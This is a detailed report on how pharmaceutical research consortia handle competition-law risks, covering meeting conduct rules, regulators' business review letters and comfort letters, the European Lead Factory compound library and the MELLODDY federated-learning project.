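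People who hear the same general warning every month probably stop listening, so the chair of a research meeting could add a sentence about that day's data. For example, she might say that members can compare readings from a test but should not say which studies the readings came from.

After that, the group should keep to the agenda. Innovative Medicines Canada requires members to stop discussing a topic at once if it is forbidden, or if anyone is unsure whether it is, and not to resume until they have consulted a lawyer. ABPI makes any worried attendee, and its own representative, responsible for asking the chair to suspend the discussion.

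If the others carry on, Sanofi's staff must leave immediately, make sure the minutes record their departure, and tell the company's lawyers. The Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical association, scienceindustries, has a similar rule in its *Competition law guidelines for associations* (2023). Sanofi admits that walking out is one of the hardest things it asks of people and suggests opening politely with "I don't think we should be discussing this topic".

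In the European Union, objecting helps protect a company legally when it receives sensitive information from a competitor. Bird & Bird explain that the company should publicly distance itself by telling the person responsible that it does not want the information. The Commission considers how the other people in the exchange understood the company's intentions, so a toxicologist who privately decides to ignore what she heard has done little to protect her employer. According to Simmons & Simmons, the company can also report the disclosure to the authorities.

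### Afterwards, and outside the room

ABPI requires both the group and ABPI's representative to approve the minutes. Sanofi's staff must request minutes if none arrive, and must ask for a correction if the minutes differ from what people said or leave out someone's departure. They can also object after the meeting if they have second thoughts. Innovative Medicines Canada wants members to report any possible discussion of a prohibited topic promptly to its lawyers. Its separate *Competition Guidelines* require each member company to run its own compliance programme, train relevant employees, and keep agendas and minutes for a reasonable period.

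Sanofi warns staff that recordings, chat messages and AI-generated notes may all count as minutes, and that competition authorities can seize them, even from private email accounts. Automatic transcripts are a particular problem for a consortium because, if the software sends them to everyone invited, an improper remark also reaches people who missed the meeting. The organiser should turn off automatic distribution and let the minute-taker check the transcript first.

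Company and trade association competition rules can also cover informal conversations that aren't on a meeting's agenda. ABPI applies its rules to talk on the way to a meeting and over coffee, and Sanofi applies its own to WhatsApp groups and social media. If someone says that an informal chat is safe because it will leave no trace, Sanofi's employees are supposed to reply that competition law applies in all circumstances.

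These rules depend almost entirely on the people present, since a consortium can't send a lawyer to every dinner. It can give each project an official message channel that consortium staff can read, and ask members not to start private ones. Training matters more. Sanofi requires yearly online training and says its guide applies to research staff as well as sales teams. Including researchers makes sense because a scientist at a conference may see an old colleague from another company as a friend rather than a competitor.

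### Where to put the lawyers

The IQ Consortium's secretariat, the law firm Faegre Drinker, handles both administration and antitrust compliance, so it should know what each group is supposed to be doing. Rx-360 has also used outside lawyers in this role. Faegre Drinker's *Consortia Management* page describes a team of lawyers, scientists, policy analysts, compliance specialists and project managers. The scientists may be especially useful, since a lawyer could easily miss that a dose or an animal species points to a particular drug. But the firm presumably earns fees for as long as the consortium continues, which gives it some reason not to be too strict.

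According to BioPharm International, more than 1,700 scientists took part in the IQ Consortium in 2020. The article does not say that a lawyer sat in on every working group. If 90 groups each met for an hour a month, having a lawyer at every meeting would take 1,080 hours a year. At a hypothetical $700 an hour, this would cost $756,000, or about $19,000 for each of 40 members, not counting preparation. A large drug company would barely notice the expense, but a small one might.

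iSAEC involved a lawyer in all its board meetings. Contreras and Vertinsky recommend that consortia have counsel independent of the members. Covering only the board is cheap. But a lawyer at board meetings won't hear what scientists say on a technical call, where they are probably more likely to mention an unpublished study.

A consortium can also keep a lawyer on call for sensitive meetings. The *Antitrust Compliance Policy* of Business Group on Health, an American employers' group, allows for lawyers to review or attend only those meetings. But somebody has to recognise a sensitive meeting in advance, and a routine discussion of laboratory methods may not look like one.

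The last option is to train the consortium's own staff to intervene. The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *Safeguards to ensure antitrust compliance at trade association meetings*, recommends experienced antitrust counsel but accepts trained staff as a minimum. Law firms have an interest in recommending lawyers, however, and *An Antitrust Primer for Attending Trade Association Meetings and Assessing Antitrust Compliance* notes that companies often send lawyers who do not specialise in antitrust. A project manager who knows the scope clause well might be more useful at a toxicology meeting than one of these lawyers. Innovative Medicines Canada lets the chair take over compliance if its representative can't attend, which seems weaker because a chair is also trying to get through the agenda.

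Nobody seems to have measured whether lawyers make scientists say less. They plausibly do, and in safety research the harm could be serious. If a toxicologist keeps quiet about an odd result because she doesn't want to ask permission, the group may endorse a test that misses some kinds of injury. Sanofi's guide could add to this caution, since it lists "non-public safety information" among its examples of usually sensitive information. But a lawyer can also make people more willing to talk by telling them straight away that a question is fine.

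For most consortia, the best compromise is probably a trained staff member at every meeting and a specialist lawyer who reviews agendas and slides. The lawyer should attend board meetings, the first meeting of each project, and any discussion of members' unpublished compounds. Otherwise, the staff member should be able to phone the lawyer during the meeting, because people will be tempted not to ask for advice if it takes two weeks.

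### A question about a shared test

Suppose six companies, A to F, each run the liver test from the illustrative scope clause in their own laboratories. Every month, each laboratory measures the same reference sample and sends its reading to the group, to show that the test works equally well everywhere. B has sent nothing since June. At the September meeting, a toxicologist from A asks why. B's scientist replies that his laboratory stopped using the test when the company dropped the only compound it was testing. A is developing a drug for the disease that compound was meant to treat.

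The clause permits discussion of test methods, so the question was proper. But the answer was improper because it revealed the timing of B's drug programme, and A now knows that it has one fewer rival. Sanofi treats information as sensitive if it is confidential, strategic, precise, about an identifiable company, and current or about the future. Unless B has already announced its decision, the answer seems to meet all five conditions.

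The chair should interrupt before anyone asks which compound it was or why B dropped it. She should say that the answer went outside the project's scope, then ask each of the other five companies to state that it doesn't want the information and won't use it, because her objection alone may not protect them all. If B's scientist keeps talking, the others should leave. Otherwise the group can move to the next item while counsel deals with the problem, by phone if necessary.

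Counsel should first ask B's scientist, in private, whether the news is already public. If it is, the group can return to the agenda item. If not, counsel should contact each company's lawyers separately. A's lawyers need to find out whether the toxicologist advises on the competing drug. If she does, they may have to keep her out of decisions about its budget and timing until B announces its decision or the information is out of date. She should report the incident to A's lawyers, not to the drug's development team. A should keep records of its earlier plans for the drug, because if it delays a trial in October, it may need to show that it decided on the delay before the meeting.

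The minute-taker has to record what happened without repeating the disclosure to everyone who receives the minutes. An entry might read:

> At 10.42, during item 3 (reference readings), an answer from Company B went beyond the agreed scope. The chair stopped the discussion. Companies A, C, D, E and F each said they did not want the information and would not use it. The chair referred the matter to counsel. The group moved to item 4 at 10.50.

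Counsel should keep a fuller account separately, along with any recording. Nobody should delete the recording, since it may be the best evidence that the others objected. Members should not assume that the fuller account will stay secret. Sanofi warns that an outside lawyer's advice to a group of competitors may not always have legal privilege, the protection that normally keeps a lawyer's advice confidential.

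If B dropped its compound because it caused liver injuries, patients taking A's drug might also be at risk, particularly if the two drugs are chemically related. The chair should still stop the conversation, but counsel should promptly ask B whether it has told the regulator everything relevant. The scope clause leaves B free to tell the regulator, which can then decide whether to warn A.

The group still needs to know whether the missing readings mean there is a problem with the test. Counsel can ask B whether a technical fault caused the gap and tell the group only yes or no. In future, the laboratories should send their readings to the independent data manager, who can ask about gaps privately and report only how much the results vary. Under the old arrangement, any member could have seen when B's readings stopped and guessed why.

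## Asking competition authorities in advance

A consortium that has written its scope clause and meeting rules can show them to a competition authority before it starts work. In the United States, it can ask the FTC's staff for an advisory opinion or the Justice Department for a business review letter. In either document, officials say whether they currently plan to oppose the project, but their answer does not make it legal.

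The Justice Department's guide to its procedure (2013) lists three usual answers: the department does not presently intend to sue, it will sue if the plan goes ahead, or it declines to say. The third answer is fairly rare, according to a speech by Okuliar, a department official (*Deputy Assistant Attorney General Okuliar Delivers Remarks*).

The FTC staff's 2010 opinion on Rx-360, a nonprofit consortium that drug and biotechnology companies formed in 2009, shows the process in detail. The opinion concerned supplier inspections, not joint research, but a research consortium also has to pass confidential documents between rivals.

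### Why drug makers wanted to share audits

Bloom (2010), who signed the opinion for the FTC's Bureau of Competition, summarises the problem as Rx-360 described it. US rules and guidance require a drug maker either to audit its suppliers' sites or to test every lot it receives. A company may have hundreds or even thousands of supplier sites, so it generally visits each only once every several years. Some suppliers have to host many customers' auditors, who examine the same equipment and records. Rx-360 wanted its members to share their existing audits and commission new ones together. The audits covered quality and safety, not finances.

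Sharing audits could reveal a company's plans. Suppose a supplier makes an ingredient used mainly in inhalers. If Company B learns that Company A has just audited this supplier, B may guess that A is developing an inhaler. Members could also use the audits to act together against a supplier, for example by threatening to stop buying from it unless it cuts its prices.

### The path of one report

Suppose Company A audited a supplier in March 2011 and offered the report to Rx-360's sharing programme. Under the rules that the FTC staff reviewed, the report would go through these steps:

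1. The supplier agrees to share it. Without this consent, the report goes no further.
2. The supplier removes trade secrets and other sensitive business information, following Rx-360's written redaction policy.
3. Rx-360's secretariat checks that no costs, product specifications or quantities remain. Outside lawyers were doing the secretariat's work in 2010.
4. The secretariat puts the report in a secure database without A's name.
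5. The supplier chooses which members may read it. They cannot see who else has access, and they must sign a confidentiality agreement.
6. Each reader decides for itself whether to buy from the supplier.
7. Access ends no later than March 2015, 48 months after the audit.

A member starts a joint audit by sending a request to the secretariat, which asks the other members whether they want to take part. The supplier learns the names of the interested companies and can refuse the audit or exclude any of them, but the companies do not learn one another's names. An outside firm carries out the audit. If it finds a serious risk to consumers or product quality, it tells the supplier and the sponsors immediately, before it drafts a report. Other members can later buy access to the final report if the supplier agrees.

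Because suppliers control access to their audit reports, they can keep bad ones from companies that did not sponsor the audit, so the database probably makes suppliers look better than they are. A supplier can also withhold a report from a company that helped to pay for it, although Rx-360 expected this only when the two were competitors. The lack of a bad report in the database therefore does not show that a supplier is safe.

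### Why the FTC staff did not object

Bloom gives four reasons why the staff had no present intention to recommend a challenge:

- **The information:** the programmes did not have an anticompetitive aim or require members to exchange prices, output, costs or capacity.
- **The safeguards:** Rx-360 would hide sponsors' names and circulate only redacted reports. Members would make their own decisions and could still run separate audits, and outside counsel would monitor compliance.
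- **Protection for suppliers:** they controlled access to their reports, independent firms did the audits, and Rx-360 would not approve or disqualify anyone.
- **The benefits:** companies and suppliers would avoid duplicate audits, and medicines might become safer or cheaper.

The staff assumed the members were competitors and used a shortened form of the rule of reason, without defining markets. A research consortium that includes most of the companies working on a disease might not get such a quick review, because the staff would probably want to know how much independent research remained outside it.

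If a supplier disputes a finding, the joint sponsors decide by majority vote what the final report will say. The staff did not mention this in their four reasons, but they should have, because it lets customers jointly make a decision that could damage their supplier. The danger is small, since the supplier can limit who reads the report and each sponsor can privately disagree with the result. Still, an independent technical reviewer would be a better judge than the customers.

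The opinion also has limits. The staff relied entirely on what Rx-360 told them and could change their recommendation if that information was wrong or the programmes changed materially. They could also rescind the opinion if the programmes proved anticompetitive, and it never bound the five-member Commission that runs the FTC. Parts of the reasoning cite the 2000 collaboration guidelines, which the agencies have since withdrawn.

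Rx-360 was still running joint audits in 2026. Its *Joint Audit Program Legislative Brief* (2026) argues that a nonprofit auditor keeps quality findings out of price negotiations, and promotes the programme as a way to spot recurring problems and emerging risks across suppliers. The 2010 opinion mainly deals with reports on individual suppliers, so Rx-360 should get new legal advice if it gives members analyses that cover many suppliers. Such analyses are probably harmless if they do not identify companies or what they buy.

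### Antibody factories in the pandemic

In July 2020, Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK asked the Justice Department about a plan to share manufacturing information. They were developing antibody treatments for COVID-19, and few factories worldwide could make such drugs on a large scale. Preparing a factory for a particular antibody could take several months. If the companies knew in advance what capacity the others had set aside, the maker of a successful treatment could arrange to use more factories as soon as regulators approved it.

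Barnett (2020), in *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*, made the request as Eli Lilly's lawyer on behalf of all six companies. Delrahim (2020), then head of the department's antitrust division, replied eight days later that the department did not presently intend to challenge the plan. The companies could share:

- technical details of relevant factories, including available capacity and dates
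- technical information about manufacturing processes
- the sources and amounts of raw materials available for these treatments.

The companies could not exchange prices, production costs or the commercial terms on which they bought materials. Each company also had to decide for itself which customers to supply and whether to invest in more capacity.

Delrahim noted that the companies were not proposing to share research plans or marketing strategies. Research plans fell outside the request's three permitted categories, though the request did not list them among its forbidden topics.

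The letter allowed the antibody companies to exchange data on capacity, which is normally risky because rivals can use such data to coordinate cuts in output. The FTC staff had counted it in Rx-360's favour that its members would not exchange these data. The antibody companies wanted them in order to produce more, but the department still interpreted the request narrowly. It took "total potential capacity", the term the companies had used, to mean only the capacity that each had independently decided it might offer for COVID-19 antibodies.

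That interpretation matters because some of the six companies competed to sell treatments for other diseases, such as asthma and leukaemia. Figures for all their factories might have let them coordinate production of those drugs too. Delrahim warned that the department would be concerned if the companies jointly moved capacity away from other treatments to raise prices, or if the move divided markets between them.

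### Shortages of hospital medicines

In Europe, the authorities had already allowed closer cooperation on medicines that were running short. Medicines for Europe is a trade association whose members supply over 67% of the medicines used in Europe, according to Bristows' *European Commission resurrects comfort letters to combat COVID-19*. On 6 April 2020, the association asked the European Commission about a plan to increase supplies of sedatives, muscle relaxants, antibiotics and other drugs for COVID-19 patients. The Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) approved the plan two days later.

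Manufacturers could estimate demand together, identify stocks and spare capacity, and supply one another with ingredients. They could also work out together which factories should switch to which medicine, so that they did not all make the same few. *EC offers antitrust reassurances to generic drugmakers cooperating on shortages* (Brennan, 2020) reported that the Commission said such coordination would normally break antitrust rules.

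In return, the association accepted these conditions:

- Any drug manufacturer could take part.
- The participants would keep minutes of every meeting and give the Commission copies of their agreements.
- They would exchange confidential information only where it was indispensable. The association or an outside party would collect companies' data and give the others only combined figures.
- The cooperation would end once the risk of shortages had passed.

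The letter did not cover discussions of prices, and companies could not raise prices by more than their costs justified. The Commission had also asked the industry to cooperate and took a steering role. Morgan Lewis' *The Return of the Comfort Letter* therefore describes the arrangement as tightly restricted. A private consortium could not use it as a precedent for deciding which member should research which disease.

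### Which safeguards recur

| | Rx-360 audits | Antibody factories | Hospital medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Not shared | Not shared | Not discussed |
| Other information | Redacted quality reports | Three listed categories | Only what is indispensable |
| Intermediary | Secretariat | None named | Association or outside party |
| Decisions | Each company alone | Each company alone | Some joint decisions on production |
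| Time limit | 48 months for each report | Length of the crisis | Until the risk of shortages ends |
| Who can take part | Any company in the drug industry, including suppliers | Six companies and potentially other manufacturers | Any drug manufacturer |

All three plans excluded prices, restricted other information to a stated purpose and had some kind of time limit. Rx-360's time limit applied only to access to each report, since the programme itself had no end date. The two American plans also left business decisions to each company.

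How companies used an intermediary depended on what they needed to know. A drug maker can learn from an audit without knowing who paid for it, so Rx-360 could hide the sponsor. But a company looking for a factory eventually has to find out who controls it. The toxicology projects discussed earlier are closer to Rx-360, because scientists can often use results from a coded compound without knowing who owns it.

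None of these clearances covers the exchange of unpublished research. Delrahim even relied on the antibody companies not collaborating on research under the plan, which left each with a reason to develop the best treatment it could. A toxicity consortium can copy the safeguards, but it can't claim that the authorities have already approved its type of project.

### Delay and disclosure

Rx-360 waited 51 days for its opinion and answered further questions by email during that time. The authorities answered the pandemic requests much faster because they treated them as urgent. The Justice Department's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* says the department aimed to resolve requests about pandemic health and safety within seven days. But Delrahim acknowledged that the faster review was "necessarily less thorough", and the antibody letter was valid for only one year.

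Ordinary business reviews generally took three to six months when the programme was active, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). The law firm thinks they may now take longer because the department is short of staff. The FTC's response period for health-care requests starts only when the agency has all the information it needs, according to its index of opinions.

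A wait of six months is tolerable for a large consortium, since some have taken at least 18 months to start. The consortium can finish its scientific plan and raise money in the meantime. The wait is more of a problem for a small project, or for one whose design keeps changing, because the letter covers only the plan the members described. Members also need to ask before they start, because the department doesn't usually review conduct that is already under way, although it made an exception for the antibody companies.

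The Justice Department can ask an applicant for any relevant data. It publishes the applicant's request and its own reply, and within 30 days it also publishes the supporting data, except for any material the applicant asks it to withhold. This publicity could discourage a company that doesn't want competitors to know about a new project.

The public part of a request need not reveal much. In the antibody case, Barnett described the types of information the companies wanted to exchange but gave no figures for any company's capacity. A toxicity consortium could likewise explain how it would code compounds without identifying them. Before sending anything confidential, its antitrust lawyer should still ask the department what further data it will want.

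Preparing a request is useful whatever the authority answers. Rx-360 submitted its antitrust policy, confidentiality agreement, redaction rules and standards for choosing auditors. A consortium with only a general promise not to share sensitive information would have to write such rules before it could explain its plan properly.

### How much protection a letter gives

A favourable letter makes a government lawsuit less likely. The Justice Department said in its 2013 guide that it had never brought a criminal case after clearing a plan that the applicant had fully disclosed. But the letter does not bind courts or private parties, as Morrison Foerster point out, so a competitor or customer can still sue.

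An American consortium can limit the damages from such a lawsuit by also filing a notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The deadline is counted from the day the members sign their agreement, so they should normally seek the business review before they sign.

A letter can also become outdated as an organization's activities change. In 1987 the Justice Department issued a letter clearing the launch of Institutional Shareholder Services, a company that advises investors on how to vote their shares. It withdrew the letter on 5 August 2026 because the company by then also offered corporate consulting, which the letter did not cover. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the withdrawal was not a finding that the company had broken the law. A consortium should therefore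 compare its activities with its letter every year, and whenever it adds a new kind of data or project.

### Whether authorities still issue them

The Justice Department issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, or about five a year, according to Morrison Foerster. In July 2020, Wolters Kluwer's *Business Review Letters* put the recent average at one a year. The pandemic was then causing a brief revival, and the department issued nine letters that year.

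The programme became inactive in 2021. Morrison Foerster reports that Dina Kallay, a senior official in the antitrust division, announced the programme's return on 8 July 2026 and gave companies an "open invitation" to apply. When the firm wrote later that month, the revived programme had not yet issued a response, so its speed and usefulness were unknown.

No similar count of recent FTC staff opinions seems to exist, but the agency has answered at least one other request from the drug industry since Rx-360's. Its *Generic Pharmaceutical Association Advisory Opinion* (2012) concerned a plan by generic drug makers to give the FDA information to help it deal with shortages.

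European companies have fewer opportunities to ask. After companies became responsible for assessing their own agreements in 2004, the Commission said it would issue no more comfort letters. It did issue one in 2020, which Bristows describes as a response to the severity of the crisis. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new or unresolved legal questions, but a consortium with an ordinary research agreement will probably have to rely on its own lawyers.

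In the United States, a request makes most sense for a standing procedure that many projects will use, as at Rx-360, or for a plan that involves unusually sensitive information. It is probably not worth the wait for a single project that tests marketed drugs and publishes everything. Officials may also need a detailed proposal before they can give a useful view. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible joint work on AI safety before deciding whether it was a problem.

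## Pooling secret compounds and test data

Drug companies have usually kept new chemistry out of joint research, but in 2013 seven of them put more than 320,000 of their compounds into a common library, the European Lead Factory. In a later project, MELLODDY, ten companies trained prediction models together on confidential test results for more than 21 million molecules. An ordinary scope clause would exclude most of this information, so the companies needed ways to use it without showing it to one another.

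A search for a new drug often starts with high-throughput screening, in which robots test a large collection of compounds against a target. Researchers call the compounds that act on the target "hits", and chemists try to turn the best ones into drugs. According to *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*, a 2013 overview, drug companies had kept their collections "tightly restricted to in-house use". A compound's structure shows what chemistry its owner has explored, and a rival who sees a promising structure may be able to patent a similar compound.

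Secrecy also leaves many compounds underused. In *The European lead factory*, Laverty, Orrling and colleagues (2015) point out that a company tests its collection only against targets in the diseases it works on. No single collection covers all the useful chemistry, so a company may find no good hit even when a competitor already has one in storage.

### The European Lead Factory

The European Lead Factory began in January 2013 as part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative. Its founding drug companies were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Janssen, Lundbeck, Merck KGaA, Sanofi and UCB. Universities and small companies ran the screening and made new compounds. Grünenthal and Servier added compounds in a second phase, which started in 2018.

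The European Lead Factory's final report, *A Decade of Collaborative Drug Discovery*, gives a total budget of €234 million: €90 million from the Innovative Medicines Initiative, €134 million in kind from the drug companies, and €10 million in kind from other partners. It also says the Innovative Medicines Initiative contributed €196.5 million in the first five years alone. That seems to be a mistake, because the Innovative Health Initiative's *ELF summary final report* gives €196 million as the whole budget for those years.

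When the library reached its target of half a million compounds, the seven companies had supplied 326,350 of them, according to the European Lead Factory's *Joint European Compound Library >500 000 compounds*. The consortium's chemists had made the other 173,745, partly from designs that outside scientists proposed. The library later grew to about 535,000.

Each drug company could test a limited number of its own targets against the whole library in return for contributing compounds. UCB told the European Lead Factory that it had shared a small part of its collection and gained access to a much larger one. This was a good deal for UCB, but it also shows that a company could join and still withhold its most valuable compounds.

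### One screening campaign

Suppose a university biologist has found a protein that helps bacteria resist antibiotics, and she wants a compound that blocks it. Paillard, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The ELF Honest Data Broker*, describe the software that controlled what each person could see. Together with the account by Laverty and colleagues, their paper gives this sequence:

1. The biologist proposes the protein and supplies a laboratory test that robots can run. Consortium experts and independent reviewers decide whether to accept it.
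2. The European Screening Centre, which has sites in Scotland and the Netherlands, tests the library against the protein.
3. The biologist and the centre's scientists narrow down the active compounds, using test results and calculated properties. They see code numbers but no structures.
4. They select up to 0.1% of the library, or about 350 compounds in 2015. A small team of the consortium's chemists can now see those structures, but not who owns them.
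5. The chemists choose up to 55 compounds, and the software asks each owner to check for conflicts with its intellectual property. The owner does not learn the target or who proposed it.
6. The biologist receives up to 50 compounds with their structures and test data, and learns which companies they came from.

An owner can refuse to release a compound at step 5, and it can keep its compounds out of the screen for a particular target to avoid a conflict of interest. Paillard and colleagues do not explain how an owner could opt out of a screen without learning the target, which is supposed to be secret. Each company could, for example, give a neutral administrator a confidential list of targets it doesn't want its compounds screened against.

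Nobody can reverse the selections in steps 4 to 6. Otherwise, a team could look at 350 structures, put them back and ask for 350 more. The software also limits searches that could reveal what is in the library. It can rate how similar a hidden compound is to one that a user uploads, on a scale from 0 to 1. With exact scores, a user could upload thousands of known structures and look for scores of exactly 1. The software therefore reports similarity only in bands of 0.1, so that an identical compound and a very close relative get the same result.

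Some information could still leak. The software stops two programmes from screening the same target, so an applicant who is refused might infer that somebody else in the consortium is already working on it. A compound's owner might also guess the target at step 5. If the owner receives a query about ten related compounds that it knows are active against one family of proteins, the new target may well belong to that family.

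Companies learned more about competitors' compounds when they screened their own targets, because each appointed its own expert to view the structures at step 4. The nine companies ran 209 such programmes, an average of 23 each. If every programme showed the expert 0.1% of the library, with no repeats, that person would see about 2.3% of it. That share is small, but it would consist of the compounds that worked against targets the company cared about. The expert should therefore stay out of related projects, like a member of a clean team.

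The drug companies also received physical copies of the whole library for their own screens. With good instruments, a company could in principle work out the structure of a competitor's compound from the sample, even if the software concealed it. The contract presumably protected against this.

### Who owned the hits

Under the European Lead Factory's second-phase terms, the person or organisation that proposed a target took ownership of the results on the hit list. These programme owners had three years of exclusive use, and the consortium withheld the listed hits from all other screens. In the first phase, they generally received only a right to use the hits, according to the European Lead Factory's *Rights and obligations 2013-2018*, but they owned any improved compounds that the consortium made for them.

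A programme owner who developed a hit commercially had to pay the consortium's members at certain milestones:

| Milestone | Payment |
|---|---|
| Publication of a first patent filing | €55,000, or a share of later income |
| Application to start trials in people | €250,000 |
| Start of mid-stage (phase II) trials | €750,000 |
| Start of late-stage (phase III) trials | €2.5 million |

A drug that reached late-stage trials would therefore cost its developer about €3.6 million in these payments. The members waived the payments for malaria and neglected tropical diseases.

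The drug companies also had the right to make the first offer for a licence. A programme owner could turn the offer down and approach other companies. But licensing to a company outside the consortium triggered an extra payment of €250,000, or €1 million once the developer had applied to start human trials. This gave the members an advantage over outside bidders. That advantage may have been a fair return for supplying the compounds, but a competition lawyer should ask whether the fee was larger than necessary to reward the members.

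The terms seem to have discouraged some academics. Laverty and colleagues admit that the consortium showed "a certain naivety" in expecting many more proposals than it received. Many university laboratories lacked a test that robots could run reliably, and the long legal documents put off scientists who wanted to get on with their research. The payment scheme was also hard to explain to outsiders.

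### Results and closure

By November 2023 the project had run more than 300 programmes, according to its final report. Companies ran 209 of them and the charity Medicines for Malaria Venture five. Universities and small companies had 108, which the consortium chose from 215 proposals. Programme owners received more than 10,000 hits, and the work led to nine patent applications, four start-ups and three drugs in clinical development.

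In the second phase, the consortium accepted 147 programmes and delivered hit lists for 105 of them, according to CORDIS's *European Screening Centre; Unique Library for Attractive Biology*, the project's official report for its last period.

*IMI European Lead Factory* (Jones, van Helden and colleagues, 2022) describes several of the results. Researchers at the University of Oxford found compounds that protect an important group of antibiotics from bacterial enzymes. A University of Sheffield programme led to a start-up, Keapstone Therapeutics, which is working on Parkinson's disease and motor neurone disease. Merck KGaA developed M4205, a drug for a type of digestive tract tumour, from a hit in the library.

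*The European Lead Factory* (Karawajczyk, Orrling and colleagues, 2017) reports that 17 of the companies' first 49 screening campaigns led to further work. This is encouraging, especially since companies had found nothing useful for some of those targets in their own collections. But Karawajczyk and colleagues all belonged to the consortium, and they give no comparable success rate for ordinary screening.

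The project ended on 30 November 2023. According to CORDIS, it closed for lack of partner support and other funding. The members had planned a foundation to keep the library available for another three years but dropped the idea. Two drug companies kept sharing compounds for six more months to finish their remaining programmes. Nobody seems to have reopened the library since.

No leak of compounds appears to have contributed to the closure. The companies had apparently handled secrecy well enough to work together for more than a decade, but they did not value the library enough to pay for it without public money. They may already have screened the targets that interested them most.

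### How MELLODDY trained a shared model

MELLODDY ran from June 2019 to May 2022, also under the Innovative Medicines Initiative. Its ten members included AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK. They wanted computer models that predict from a molecule's structure whether it will act on a target or cause harm. These models improve with more examples, but most of the companies' data had no patent protection, and no company would give its data to the others.

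They used federated learning, a method of training a model on data that stays with its owners. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, explain how it worked:

1. Each company converts its compounds and test results into a standard format, removes the names of tests and targets, and puts the data in its own private cloud account.
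2. All ten start with identical copies of the shared part of the model.
3. Each company runs the model on a batch of its data and calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors.
4. Each company disguises its adjustments and sends them to a central server.
5. The server adds the ten sets together and returns the total.
6. The companies update their copies and repeat the process from step 3.

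The disguise in step 4 uses secret numbers that cancel out. Suppose companies A, B and C want to change one number in the model by 2, 5 and -1. A and B agree on a secret number, 40, which A adds to its figure and B subtracts from its own. B and C do the same with 17, and A and C with 8. The server receives 50, -18 and -26. It cannot tell from these what any company calculated, but they add up to 6, the same as the original three figures. The MELLODDY companies also added a number known to all of them but not to the server, so the server could not read even the total.

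The companies shared only the part of each model that learned general patterns in chemistry. Each company kept private the part that used those patterns to predict the results of its own laboratory tests. Companies with different tests could therefore work together without revealing what they were testing for.

Before the companies put in their data, an outside security firm examined the system, and the companies' own experts checked the firm's findings. After that, at least three companies had to review every change to the software.

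### A small but general improvement

All ten companies got better predictions than they could from their own data alone. The typical improvement was 4% for deciding whether a molecule is active and 2% for estimating how active it is. The models could also make confident predictions about a wider range of molecules. Oldenhof and colleagues put this last gain at 10%, while *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives a median of 12%.

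The 4% and 2% figures are shares of the gap between the score of a company's own model and a perfect score. According to the review, the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at picking out active molecules, where 1 is perfect. For a model that scored 0.7, a 4% gain would be 4% of the remaining 0.3, or 0.012, which would raise its score to about 0.71.

This is a small gain from 2.6 billion data points. It could still be useful, since companies use these predictions to decide which molecules to make and test. The project spent $1.189 million on computing in its third year, which is cheap for ten large drug companies, though that excludes the cost of the staff who built and ran the system.

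*MELLODDY* (2022), the project's results paper, reports markedly larger gains for safety tests and for predicting how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Companies tend to regard toxicity data as less sensitive than data on their targets, so a project limited to safety might have been easier to agree on and still captured much of the benefit. But the safety predictions may have improved partly because the shared model had also learned from the other data. More data kept helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

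### What could still leak

The most basic attack on such a model is membership inference, in which someone tries to find out whether a given chemical structure was in the training data. Oldenhof and colleagues report that this works with over 90% accuracy on a single company's undisguised adjustments. A competitor able to do this might learn that the company was studying a particular compound.

The secret numbers stop this by hiding each company's adjustments inside the total. A member can still attack the total and learn that one of the others has used the compound, but not which one. This protection is weaker when only one company is known to work on that kind of chemistry. It also fails if a company joins or leaves during training, because an attacker can compare the models before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups.

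In its security analysis, the project assumed that members would follow the procedure honestly, even if they were curious about one another's data. This was reasonable, since a company that corrupted the shared model would also damage its own. The project considered adding random noise to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but found that the noise made the predictions unacceptably worse.

A published model can still expose the molecules it was trained on, according to *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024). A consortium that promises open results therefore has to decide whether to publish the model itself or only a description of how well it works.

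Secrecy also made it harder to test models fairly, which requires keeping compounds similar to the test compounds out of the training data. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the similarity between two companies' structures was sensitive, so nobody could make a full comparison. The companies needed a way to sort their compounds consistently without comparing them all directly.

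### Newer federated projects

Drug companies have since applied the method to other kinds of data. In 2025 the AI Structural Biology Consortium, whose members include AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, set out to train OpenFold3 on the companies' unpublished data. OpenFold3 predicts the structures of proteins and how drug molecules bind to them.

*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, an article from April 2026, describes two more projects. One is FAITE, a pilot in which five companies are testing federated learning on data about antibodies and other biologic drugs. Marti Head of Amgen, one of the five, said companies produce these data under different conditions and in different formats, which limits how well a model carries over from one company to another. Federated learning does not solve this, so the members still have to agree on how to prepare their data.

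The other is Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which gives other companies access to some of Lilly's models. In return, they let Lilly train the models on their data, also by federated learning. A competitor leads the project instead of a neutral body. Before joining, a small company should find out who can see its adjustments and whether it can keep using the improved models if it leaves.

Some companies still pool the data directly. Members of the European project eTRANSAFE shared more than 10,000 drug safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, and then explored sharing raw toxicity data to train models.

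### A trusted broker or a shared computation

The European Lead Factory relied on an honest broker, a neutral party that holds the secrets and controls who sees them. eTOX also used one for animal studies, and Rx-360's secretariat acted as one for audits. MELLODDY didn't need an outsider to hold the companies' data.

| | European Lead Factory | MELLODDY |
|---|---|---|
| What users received | Up to 50 real compounds | Better predictions |
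| Who held the secrets | A central database | Each company held its own |
| What members had to trust | The database's host, its administrators and the other members | The software and the other members |
| What could leak | Any structure, if the database failed | Whether a known compound was in the data |
| Reported cost | €234 million over 11 years, including compounds and laboratory work | $1.2 million for computing in the third year |

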